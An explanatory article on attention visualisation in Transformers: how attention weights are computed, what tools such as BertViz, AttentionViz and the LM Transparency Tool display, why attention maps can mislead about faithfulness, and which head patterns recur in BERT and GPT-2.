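# Attention visualisation for Transformers: BertViz, attention rollout and flow, and gradient-weighted relevance maps

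## What does an attention weight measure?

Attention visualisation is a family of techniques for inspecting Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still describes the Transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Inside a Transformer, components called attention heads combine information from different parts of the input, using numbers between 0 and 1 called attention weights. Visualisation tools draw these weights as lines or coloured grids, or turn them into a score for every piece of the input. Researchers use the results to study how a model works and to explain individual predictions.

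The simplest tools, such as BertViz, display the attention weights of individual heads. Attention rollout and attention flow combine the weights of all layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches the later layers. Gradient-weighted relevance maps also account for how sensitive one particular output is to the weights. All these methods start from the attention weight, which has an exact and rather narrow meaning.

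### One token through one layer

A Transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. A Transformer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation. The vectors in its base model have 512 entries.

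In the input "the dog barked", an attention head multiplies the vector at the position of "barked" by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head does the same at every other position. It then compares the query of "barked" with the key of each position by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

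For example, suppose the query of "barked" is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the keys are (0, 0, 1, 0) for "the", (2, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "barked". The dot products of the query with these keys are 0, 4 and 2. The head divides them by the square root of the number of entries in each key, √4 = 2, and gets scores of 0, 2 and 1. A function called softmax then raises e to each score, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides by the total, 11.11. The resulting attention weights are 0.09 for "the", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.24 for "barked".

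The values come in only now. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the head computes 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 1.58). For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the computation reads

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. As Vaswani and colleagues explain, if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores and softmax hands nearly everything to one position. Without the division, "dog" in the example would get 0.87.

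The softmax part of the formula is the attention map. It has a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token. Every row sums to 1, so a head must always attend to something, and each weight is one position's share of attention relative to the other positions in the same row.

Another learned matrix, the output projection, maps the weighted sum back to the model's full width. The model adds the result to the vector already at "barked". This running vector is called the residual stream, and every component adds its output to it rather than replacing it. Next, a small two-step network called the feed-forward block processes each position separately and adds its own output to the stream. The layers also rescale the vectors to control their size, a step called layer normalisation. Attention and the feed-forward block together make one layer.

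*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites these steps as two separate mathematical parts. Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the value matrix and output projection determine what it reads there and what it writes at the destination. An attention map contains only the first part.

### Heads, layers and masks

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 entries, and stacked six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. They describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the simpler procedure of cutting the output matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its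 own block, and adding all the products to the residual stream. So it makes sense to speak of what one head contributed, and to draw one map per head. BERT-Large, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 maps for every input.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically, up through the layers at one position, and attention as running horizontally, from one position to another within a layer. Information moves between tokens only through attention.

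Models differ in which crossings they allow:

- In an encoder, such as BERT or ViT, every position may attend to every other. Both models add an artificial token called [CLS] to the input, and a classifier reads its answer from the final vector at that position. Many maps in the literature show only the [CLS] row for this reason.
- In a decoder, such as the GPT models, a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly 0.
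- An encoder-decoder, such as the original translation Transformer, has both kinds of attention plus a connecting kind, in which queries from the output text meet keys and values from the encoded input text.

Masking creates patterns in the attention map that have nothing to do with language. In a decoder's map, the upper right triangle is empty. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row always holds a single 1. The second row divides its total between two positions and the third among three, so early tokens accumulate weight simply because more tokens can attend to them. In the example, "barked" comes last and can attend to all three tokens, so its weights could come from either an encoder or a decoder. The row for "dog" would differ between the two, because "dog" can attend to "barked" only in an encoder.

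### A position is not a word

An attention weight shows how a head mixes the vectors at its own layer. In the first layer, the vector at the position of "dog" contains only the embedding of "dog" and information about its place in the sentence. Each layer's heads add information from other positions, so from the second layer on, the vector already mixes several input tokens.

Suppose a made-up sentiment classifier reads "[CLS] not good". In layer 1, a head at "good" gives a weight of 0.7 to "not" and adds information about the negation to the residual stream at "good". In layer 2, a head at [CLS] gives 0.9 to "good" and 0.02 to "not", and the negation reaches [CLS] through the position of "good". The layer-2 map shows one thick line, to "good", so a reader might wrongly conclude that the model overlooked the negation. The weights in the map are correct, but each label marks a position, which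 by layer 2 can also hold information from other words.

Real attention maps are easy to misread as showing attention to the words themselves. *The Illustrated Transformer*, a widely read tutorial, shows a map from the top of an encoder and explains that, for the word "it", part of the attention focused on "The Animal" and added part of its representation to that of "it". Strictly, the head drew on the vectors at those two positions, after all the lower layers had added to them. The vector at "Animal" may well still mostly represent the animal, but the map doesn't show whether it does.

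Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, distinguish "embedding attention", which is attention to the vectors of the layer below, from "token attention", which is attention to the original input. A model computes only embedding attention, so an analyst has to estimate token attention. Their two methods, rollout and flow, attempt this. The mixing also affects the weights themselves, since higher layers compute their queries and keys from mixed vectors. Elhage and colleagues found heads in two-layer models that attended to positions determined entirely by what a first-layer head had moved.

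### Three questions for one picture

People try to answer at least three questions with attention visualisations: which tokens a head attends to, which inputs shaped an output, and what would change if the head behaved differently.

An attention map records the weight a head gives each token in its weighted sum. For a single input, the map gives these weights exactly. A claim about what the head does in general needs many inputs, because the weights change with every sentence.

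Finding which inputs shaped an output requires tracing information from the input tokens through the value vectors, the other heads, the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. A single attention map shows none of these. In the "not good" example, the layer-2 map correctly shows the head's attention weights, but using it to judge how "not" influenced the output leads to the wrong conclusion.

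The question of what would change if the head acted differently is a causal one. If someone forced the layer-2 head to ignore "good", the verdict might flip, or it might stay the same because another head carries the same information to [CLS]. Elhage and colleagues mention, as one difficulty of reading a model's parameters, that a head may do nothing in some situation because another already does the job. Only an intervention, or a good approximation to one, can distinguish these cases.

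The usual approximation uses gradients, which take little compute. For each number inside the network, a gradient gives the rate at which a chosen output would rise or fall if only that number changed slightly. Because this rate is accurate only for small changes, it may mispredict the effect of a large one, such as deleting a word.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with the example of a judge who sees one alongside a prediction about reoffending.

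Showing that an explanation helps users does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights don't show which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

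Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap over the input as a claim that some parts mattered more to the decision than others. One can test this claim by deleting the words with the highest scores and seeing whether the prediction changes. A heatmap also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption they report without endorsing. "Not good" is a small counterexample, because the effect of "not" depends on the word after it, and two separate scores cannot express this. Partly because such cases will always turn up, Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

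### From alignment heatmaps to the Tensor2Tensor viewer

Attention visualisations predate the Transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a translation system built from recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. For each French word it produced, the system computed a set of weights over the English words, summing to 1. A small neural network computed the scores behind these weights, whereas the Transformer uses dot products. The paper shows the weights as greyscale grids, with English along one side and French along the other, where white is 1 and black is 0.

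These grids were persuasive. Most of the light squares lie along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, but they leave it where the order differs. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the system first aligned "zone" with "Area", skipping two words, and then moved back through "Economic" and "European". Bahdanau and colleagues observed that the alignments agreed well with their intuition, which is evidence of plausibility as defined above.

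In Bahdanau and colleagues' model, the attention weights applied to "annotations", one per English word. Two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, built each annotation from the whole sentence, with an emphasis on its own word and those nearby. The paper described a weight as the importance of an annotation, but when it discussed the visualisations, it described a weight as the importance of a position in the source sentence. The difference between these descriptions is fairly small for a model with a single layer of attention and annotations centred on their own words, but much larger in the upper half of a deep Transformer.

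Attention maps in translation can be checked against an outside standard, which most later uses lack. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed the maps of several attention designs next to a "gold" reference alignment. Its English-to-German maps were less sharp than Bahdanau's English-to-French maps, and the paper suggests this may be because German is the harder target. No such reference exists for which words a sentiment classifier should attend to in its ninth layer.

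Other tools replaced the grid with lines. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a debugging tool for translation models, links source words to output words and leaves out the weakest quarter of the links at each step to reduce clutter. With the Transformer, clutter became the main problem, because each sentence now had dozens or hundreds of grids instead of one. Vaswani and colleagues put a few examples in an appendix, all from layer 5 of 6. In one, several heads at the word "making" attend to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads link "its" to what it refers to. The captions use hedged phrases such as "apparently involved in" and "seems related to".

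Llion Jones, one of the paper's eight authors, wrote an interactive viewer for attention patterns, released in 2017 with Tensor2Tensor, Google's code library for Transformers. It shows one layer at a time, with the tokens in two columns, the weights as lines between them, and the layer's heads overlaid in different colours. Elhage and colleagues think that the study of attention patterns in Transformers probably began with Jones's pictures. His viewer handled the encoder-decoder models used for translation. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) describes BertViz, which extends the viewer to BERT and GPT-2 and adds views of the whole model and of individual neurons.

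## How do BertViz and similar tools display attention heads?

BertViz is a free Python package by Jesse Vig that draws attention weights inside a notebook, a document in which researchers run code and see the results beneath it. The user loads a model, runs a sentence through it, and passes the attention weights and tokens to BertViz. Its documentation describes three displays. The head view shows attention in one layer, the model view shows attention across all layers, and the neuron view shows how a single head computes its attention weights.

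### The head view

The head view keeps the layout of Jones's viewer, with two columns of tokens and a colour for each head. Lines run from the attending tokens on the left to the attended tokens on the right, and a thicker line means a larger weight. With the weights from the earlier example, "barked" in "the dog barked" would have a thick line to "dog" (0.67), a thinner one to itself (0.24) and a faint one to "the" (0.09).

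Users choose a layer from a menu and click coloured squares to switch its heads on and off. This is necessary because the number of lines grows quickly. In BERT, 20 tokens give 400 lines per head, or 4,800 for a layer of 12 heads. Users can also select one token to see only its lines. For BERT, which accepts a pair of sentences as input, another filter shows only the lines that run from one sentence to the other.

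In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig uses this view to look for gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. He gave the small version of GPT-2 two prompts to continue. In both, a doctor asks a nurse a question, and the next sentence begins with "She" in one prompt and "He" in the other. After "She", GPT-2 produced a puzzled reply to the question, which makes "She" the nurse. After "He", it produced a question to "her" about heart attacks, which makes "He" the doctor.

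Vig then found a head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In this head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Since the prompts are otherwise identical, the pronoun must cause the difference in the weights.

The weights don't show that this head produced the two continuations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and others may carry the same association between gender and occupation. Vig is cautious too, writing that the head "appears to" resolve the pronouns and that the tool may help to find a source of "potential" bias. Two sentences about one pair of occupations are also weak evidence of how the head treats others, such as engineers or teachers. Testing whether the head matters would require an intervention, a method Vig later used in a causal study of gender bias.

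### The model view

The model view shows all heads as a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. BERT-Large fills 24 × 16 = 384 cells, and BERT-Base fills 12 × 12 = 144. The thumbnails have no room for words, so only the shape of each pattern is visible. Parallel lines with a slight slope mean every token attends to a neighbour, and lines that converge on one point mean all tokens attend to the same token. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the tokens.

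Vig's example for this view is paraphrase detection, the task of determining whether two sentences mean the same thing. He looks for heads that connect the two sentences, because these might show which words the model treats as similar or different. Such heads are easy to spot because the first sentence is at the top of both columns and the second is at the bottom, so lines between the sentences cross in the middle and form a cross-hatch. Layer 3, head 0 has this pattern (BertViz numbers layers and heads from 0).

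The cross-hatch shows that a head moves information between the sentences. It is reasonable to assume that the head helps detect paraphrases, but it could link the sentences for some other purpose, and Vig's paper reports no test in which removing these heads makes the model worse at the task. The model view is still useful because it narrows 384 heads down to a handful worth testing.

Browsing the grid can also reveal unexpected patterns. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows a grid for GPT-2 in which many heads put all their attention on the first token. It proposes that a head defaults to this pattern when the input lacks whatever the head responds to.

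### The neuron view

The neuron view shows how one head computes its attention weights for a selected token. "Neuron" here means a single entry of a query or key vector. The view draws each 64-entry vector as a strip of coloured cells, blue for positive values and orange for negative, with stronger colour for larger magnitudes. From left to right, it shows the selected token's query, every token's key, the entry-by-entry product of the query and each key, their dot product, and the weight after the softmax.

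Two entries are enough to see how this works. If the query is (2, 1) and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the view would contain these numbers:

| Token | Key | Query × key, entry by entry | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The entry-by-entry column shows that token A scores higher because of the first neuron, which adds 2 to A's score and nothing to B's. If that entry of the query were 0 instead of 2, the dot products would be 0 and 1, and the weights would swap to 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B.

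To see whether a neuron affects the attention weights, one has to compare the cells down its column, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A neuron that adds 5 to every token's score produces bright blue cells all the way down without changing the weights.

Vig used the neuron view to examine a GPT-2 head in which each token attends most to itself and its near neighbours, and less and less to earlier tokens. He found that the query vectors were nearly the same for every token except the first, and that in a small number of neurons the product of query and key falls steadily as the distance grows. These neurons seem to account for most of the decline in attention.

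Identical queries can produce a pattern that depends on distance because the mask hides later tokens. Suppose the keys contain information about position, so that every query gives the tokens at positions 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 1 and 2. The third token's attention weights are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The mask excludes the third token from the second token's row, so the weights there are 0.27 and 0.73. In both rows, each step back divides the weight by 2.72, so attention seems to fade with distance from the attending token.

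This example gives firmer results than the other two because the weights can be calculated from the displayed numbers. For the input shown, the neurons Vig marks do produce the decay. He also concludes that the weights are largely independent of the text's content. Similar queries aren't enough to establish this, because they show only that the attending token's content hardly matters. The content of the attended tokens could still affect the weights through their keys.

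Vig suggests that editing these neurons could control how far back the head attends, perhaps further for a scientific text than for a children's story, but he didn't test this. Whether the generated text would change depends on how the rest of the model uses this head's output, and BertViz doesn't display that. Vig lists the value vectors among the features he would like to add.

### Linking the layers

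BertViz draws each layer separately, so readers have to work out how information passes from one to the next. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a viewer that connects the layers. The tool works differently from Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow, a maximum-flow method with almost the same name.

Attention Flows starts at the [CLS] token in the last layer of BERT and keeps every token to which at least one head gives a weight above a threshold set by the user. It then repeats this step for each kept token, one layer at a time, down to the first layer. It draws the result as rings, with [CLS] in the centre and earlier layers further out. In the earlier "not good" example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep "good" in layer 2 (weight 0.9) and then "not" in layer 1 (weight 0.7), so the outer ring would show the negation that was missing from the layer-2 map.

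The tool also gives each token an influence score. For each layer, it counts the heads through which the tokens it has kept attend to that token. It halves the count for each step away from the last layer, then averages over the layers. For example, a token with a count of 4 in the last layer and 6 in the layer below scores (4 + ½ × 6) / 2 = 3.5, which the tool rounds up and displays as four dots out of five. A weight barely above the threshold counts as much as one of 0.99.

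DeRose and colleagues built the tool to compare BERT after its general training on large amounts of text with the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training on one task. Turquoise marks attention found only in the general model, purple marks attention found only in the fine-tuned one, and orange marks attention found in both. In examples of paraphrase detection where the sentences differed in meaning, only the fine-tuned model attended to the words that made the difference. In examples of entailment, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the general model tended to attend to nouns, while the fine-tuned model attended more to verbs and prepositions, such as "located in".

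These patterns make sense for the tasks, but they come from individual sentences, and DeRose and colleagues list the selection of examples as a limitation. Their entailment model is only 68.6% accurate on a yes-or-no task, so a model with sensible-looking attention can still give many wrong answers.

They asked three language researchers and seven online participants with some training in computer science to try the tool. All seven online participants found that the fine-tuned model attended better to details that mattered for the task, which is a judgement of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. One researcher called the central display rather complex.

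### Adding knowledge about language

A line to a position doesn't show what the vector there contains. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) addresses this by taking the vector at a chosen position and layer and searching a collection of text for the 50 tokens whose vectors point in the most similar direction. It displays these tokens in their sentences and tallies their grammatical properties, which the collection records for every word.

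In their main example, Hoover and colleagues have BERT predict the hidden word "escape" in a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub to escape the din of her city. In layer 1, the closest matches to the hidden word's vector are mostly punctuation and words like "the", so the vector holds no useful information about the missing word yet. By layer 6, most matches are verbs.

exBERT can run the same search on the output of heads, alone or combined. With all the heads of layer 5 together, 18 of the 50 matches attended most to the direct object of a verb, the role that "din" plays in the sentence. No single head in the layer showed this pattern, while heads 6 and 9 together did, though with some confusion. A user who clicks through BertViz one head at a time would have missed it.

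The matches depend on the collection, which here was a single book, *The Wizard of Oz*. They show what information a vector resembles, but not whether later layers use it.

*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) draws the grammatical links of a sentence, such as the one between a verb and its object, beside the attention of selected heads. An overview shows each head as a circle. Blue circles are heads that match grammar, red circles are heads that match meaning, and larger circles are heads that count as more important.

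To score a head on grammar, Dodrio treats the token each word attends to most as the head's prediction of a grammatical link. It calculates how accurate these predictions are for each type of link and uses the highest accuracy as the score. The score for meaning compares how much attention each token receives with how strongly it expresses a sentiment or, if the dataset lacks sentiment scores, with how much it contributes to the model's prediction.

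By default, Dodrio scores a head's importance by its largest attention weight, averaged over many inputs. This measures how concentrated the head's attention is, not how much the model depends on it. Wang and colleagues see this difference in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where every head scores close to 1. All the circles are therefore the same size, and the score can't be used to rank the heads. Dodrio offers a sum of gradients as an alternative measure.

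### Many inputs in one picture

All the tools described so far draw attention for one input at a time, although exBERT searches a collection for comparison. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead plots the queries and keys of many inputs together. It draws each token as two points, one for its query and one for its key, and places queries close to the keys they would attend to. For language models, the plots contain about 200 sentences, or roughly 10,000 points per head.

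Attention depends on dot products, and a scatterplot shows distances, so Yeh and colleagues had to bring the two into line. They make two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged:

- They shift all the keys of a head by the same vector, so that the cloud of keys lies on top of the cloud of queries. With the query (2, 1) from the example above, adding (1, 1) to both keys raises the dot products from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4. The difference is still 1, so the weights stay at 0.67 and 0.33.
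- They multiply all queries by some number and divide all keys by the same number. This doesn't affect the dot products, but it stops the queries from huddling in a tiny cluster inside a wide cloud of keys, which had happened with GPT-2.

They then measured how well distance tracks the dot product. A correlation of −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher dot products. The average over heads was −0.938 for BERT, −0.792 for GPT-2, and −0.873 and −0.884 for two versions of ViT. Distance is therefore a good guide to the dot product in BERT and a rougher one in GPT-2. Reducing 64 dimensions to two or three for display can add distortion.

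Some heads form recognisable shapes. Several in layer 3 of BERT form spirals, and when Yeh and colleagues coloured one of them by word position and checked it in single sentences, they found that it attends to the next token. In ViT they found one head that groups image patches by hue and another by brightness. The shapes suggest what a head does across many inputs, which a single attention map can't do. However, a query and a key that are close together in the plot may come from different sentences. The model never compares such a pair, so the plot shows only what would happen if it did.

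### Flow through the whole network

The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) and InTraVisTo show the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream as well as attention. In the *LM Transparency Tool*, the user picks a prediction, and the tool traces it back from the top of the model to the input. At each step it estimates how much each component contributed and draws only those above a threshold. The user can then look at just the heads estimated to matter for that prediction instead of searching through thousands.

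Clicking on a connection shows the head mainly responsible for it, along with two grids, an attention map and a contribution map. The contribution map shows how much each token added to the result through that head. The attention weights in a row always sum to 1, even if the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The contributions instead sum to the head's estimated importance, so an unimportant head has an almost empty contribution map.

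Tufanov and colleagues say that the LM Transparency Tool's method is about 100 times faster than typical activation-patching alternatives, in which researchers replace an activation inside the model with its value from another input and measure the effect on the output. Patching needs a new run of the model for every replacement, while the tool estimates importance from one ordinary run. However, the tool doesn't test these estimates by changing anything in the model. Tufanov and colleagues recommend it for forming and checking hypotheses faster.

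*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) also lets the user change things. It combines a grid of the words that best match the vector at each layer and position with a Sankey diagram, where band width shows the size of a flow. The tool splits the flow at each block in proportion to the vectors' lengths. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to a residual stream of length 3, a quarter of the flow goes to attention and three quarters to the stream. The attention share then spreads over the earlier positions according to the attention weights, averaged over all heads. Averaging hides differences between heads, so a position that gets 0.9 from one head and 0.1 from another looks the same as one that gets 0.5 from both.

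Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an error. They asked a version of Mistral 7B, an open language model, to reverse the digits of 13843234, and it produced 43234381, with the 8 and one of the 3s in the wrong order. The grid showed that a feed-forward block near the top of the model had produced the correct 8, but this did not replace the 3. The diagram showed 1.7% of the flow passing through this block, compared with at least 1.8% for the others in its layer. They therefore suggest that the model computed the right digit and then lost it.

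A gap of a tenth of a percentage point is weak evidence for that. Brunello and colleagues then replaced the 3 inside the model with an 8. The digits now came out in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end. Writing an 8 into the stream makes an 8 a likely output whatever went wrong beforehand, so the result doesn't show where the error arose. They don't claim that it does, and they note that their tool is not built around formal causal analysis.

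### What the tools need from a model

BertViz can draw only the attention weights it receives. It works with most models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard collection of code for running open models, if the user sets `output_attentions` to true when loading the model. It also works with other models if their attention weights are available in the same format. It can't be used with models available only through a company's paid interface, because these return text and not attention weights.

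The documentation for *BertViz* 1.4.1 gives sample code but doesn't list the Transformers releases it supports, so users have to test their own combination of versions. The neuron view is much more restricted because it needs queries and keys, which the Transformers library doesn't return. Vig rewrote the code of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa to expose them, and the view works only with these three models. In March 2024 a user asked on the project's *Issues* page for a version that supports Meta's Llama models, but the documentation still lists only the original three.

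The LM Transparency Tool comes with support for GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Users can add any model that works with TransformerLens, a library for reading the inner states of language models, but have to write their own connection for other models. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters and warn that larger ones, which have to run on several machines, might not work.

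Another obstacle is that many current models, for speed, compute attention without storing the map that these tools display. They use fused kernels, which are programs for graphics processors that combine several steps. FlashAttention is the best known. Ordinary code computes and stores the whole attention map, then multiplies it by the values. A fused kernel works through the tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals, so the whole map is never available to display.

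In the "barked" example, the exponentials of the scores were 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the values were (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The kernel sums the exponentials, which gives 11.11, and sums the values multiplied by their exponentials, which gives (3.72, 17.50). At the end it divides the second total by the first, which gives (0.33, 1.58), the same output as before. The kernel never computes the weight of 0.67 for "dog", because it has already discarded the 7.39 by the time the total is complete, so it cannot return the weights. To see them, one has to load the model with the slower ordinary code, which Hugging Face's library calls "eager", or recompute them from the queries and keys.

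Some recent models replace most of their ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers, which are even harder to display. These layers drop the softmax, so they can multiply keys by values first and apply the query afterwards, without computing a separate weight for each token. Suppose the query is (2, 1), the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their values are the single numbers 10 and 20. The layer stores the summary 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1) = (10, 20), and applying the query gives 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 40. With more tokens, the summary stays the same size and their contributions blend together.

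An analyst can still multiply the query by each key afterwards and treat the products as weights, but they may be negative and need not sum to 1. Many such layers also shrink or partly overwrite earlier contributions as they process more tokens, which the products don't reflect. These layers have no attention map in the usual sense, and the head view can't display one until someone decides what should count as a weight.

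Long inputs are hard to visualise even when the weights are available. As Hoover and colleagues note, the map of one head for N tokens is an N × N grid, so doubling the input quadruples the map. A sentence of 20 tokens gives 400 entries per head, and 1,000 tokens give a million. At 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the map has 10¹⁰ entries. At two bytes per entry, that takes 20 gigabytes for one head and 20 terabytes for a model with 1,000 heads. A decoder's mask sets nearly half of the entries to 0, but that doesn't help much. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel would have to represent 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights.

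Vig designed BertViz for short inputs. According to its documentation, long ones slow it down and can break the connection in Colab, Google's online notebook service. Displaying only some of the layers, as recommended there, eases the load on the browser, but in the sample code the model has already computed and returned the maps of every layer by then. A question about a single token requires only that token's row of the map. For an input of 100,000 tokens, the row contains 100,000 weights per head, which a short program can calculate from one query and the stored keys without building the rest of the map.

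## Which attention patterns recur, and what do they show?

The same few patterns recur when people inspect attention maps head by head. Some heads attend to a neighbouring token, some spread their attention over the whole input, many attend to punctuation or to the first token, and a few follow grammatical relations. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured how common these patterns are in BERT-Base by recording the maps of all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage had up to 128 tokens and contained two consecutive paragraphs, with [CLS] at the start and a separator token, [SEP], after each paragraph.

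### Neighbours, averages and separators

A head that attends to the previous token appears in the grid as a diagonal stripe one cell to the left of the main diagonal, and a head that attends to the next token appears as a stripe one cell to the right. Clark and colleagues found four heads that give more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five that give more than half to the next. Most of these are in the lower half of the model. Few heads attend much to the current token. In a decoder, the mask rules out next-token heads, but previous-token heads are useful because the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues describe, which continue repeated sequences, depend on a previous-token head.

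Other heads attend to nearly everything, which gives an even grey row. Clark and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is calculated by multiplying each weight by its natural logarithm, adding the products and reversing the sign. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and highest when all tokens get the same amount. The earlier row for "barked", with weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, has an entropy of 0.83, the same as an even split over e^0.83 ≈ 2.3 tokens.

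The broadest heads in BERT are mostly in the lower layers. Each typically gives no word more than 10% of its attention, so its output is close to a plain average of the value vectors. The [CLS] token also attends broadly in the last layer, with an entropy of 3.89, equivalent to an even split over about 49 tokens. This makes sense because BERT uses the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second paragraph follows the first.

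When many tokens attend to the same token, the map has a vertical stripe. In BERT, the stripe tends to fall on [CLS] in the early layers, on [SEP] in the middle layers, and on full stops and commas in the deep layers. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] gets over half of all attention, whereas an even split across a 128-token input would give its two [SEP] tokens about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues think heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply to the current word. In head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They consider this explanation more likely than the idea that [SEP] collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to use. To do that, [SEP] would have to attend widely over the paragraph, but it gives over 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

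Clark and colleagues also calculated how sensitive BERT's training loss is to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, the gradients for attention to [SEP] are very small, so slightly increasing or decreasing that attention would hardly change the predictions. This supports their explanation, but removing all attention to [SEP] would shift it to other tokens, whose value vectors might matter a good deal.

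### Heads that match grammar

Clark and colleagues tested heads for grammar on *Wall Street Journal* articles in which each word is labelled with the word that governs it. As in Dodrio, they took the word that each word attends to most, excluding itself, [CLS] and [SEP], as the head's prediction. They compared the best head for each grammatical relation with the best fixed offset, a rule such as "always pick the next word" that needs no knowledge of language.

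| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy of head (%) | Accuracy of fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | the, dog | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | ball, threw | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | was, seen | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive and noun | her, house | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | in, garden | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
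| Subject and verb | dog, barked | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun and noun it modifies | stock, market | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Particle and verb | up, gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No single head handles grammar as a whole, and the heads that track particular relations differ in how much they improve on a baseline that always guesses the word at a fixed distance. Accuracy for particles is 99.1%, but guessing the neighbouring word already gets 91.4%. The score for direct objects is lower but much more impressive, because no fixed distance gets more than 40%. For nouns that modify nouns, the head is no better than the baseline.

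Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on coreference, where different expressions refer to the same thing, such as "the president" and "she". In 65% of cases, head 5-4 attended most from one such expression to an earlier expression for the same thing. Picking the nearest candidate was correct in 27% of cases, picking the nearest one with the same main word in 52%, and using a simple system of hand-written rules in 69%.

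Researchers have since found heads of this kind in decoders. In GPT-2 small, four heads attend from verbs to their subjects clearly more often than a fixed-position rule would predict. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-2 relies on them. They used 48 fragments such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed. They forced all four heads at "is" to attend only to "bed". If GPT-2 uses these heads to identify the subject, it should now prefer "made" to "blooming".

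On their scale, 1 means the model has the same preference as for "The flower is", and 0 means it has the same preference as for "The bed is". The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Timkey and Linzen also compared the four heads with random sets of four. The grammar heads did not have a significantly larger effect than random heads on the two chosen endings, but they did over all possible next words. The result covers one small model and one sentence structure. Still, it rules out the simplest reading of these maps, that GPT-2 finds subjects through these four heads alone. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may carry the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

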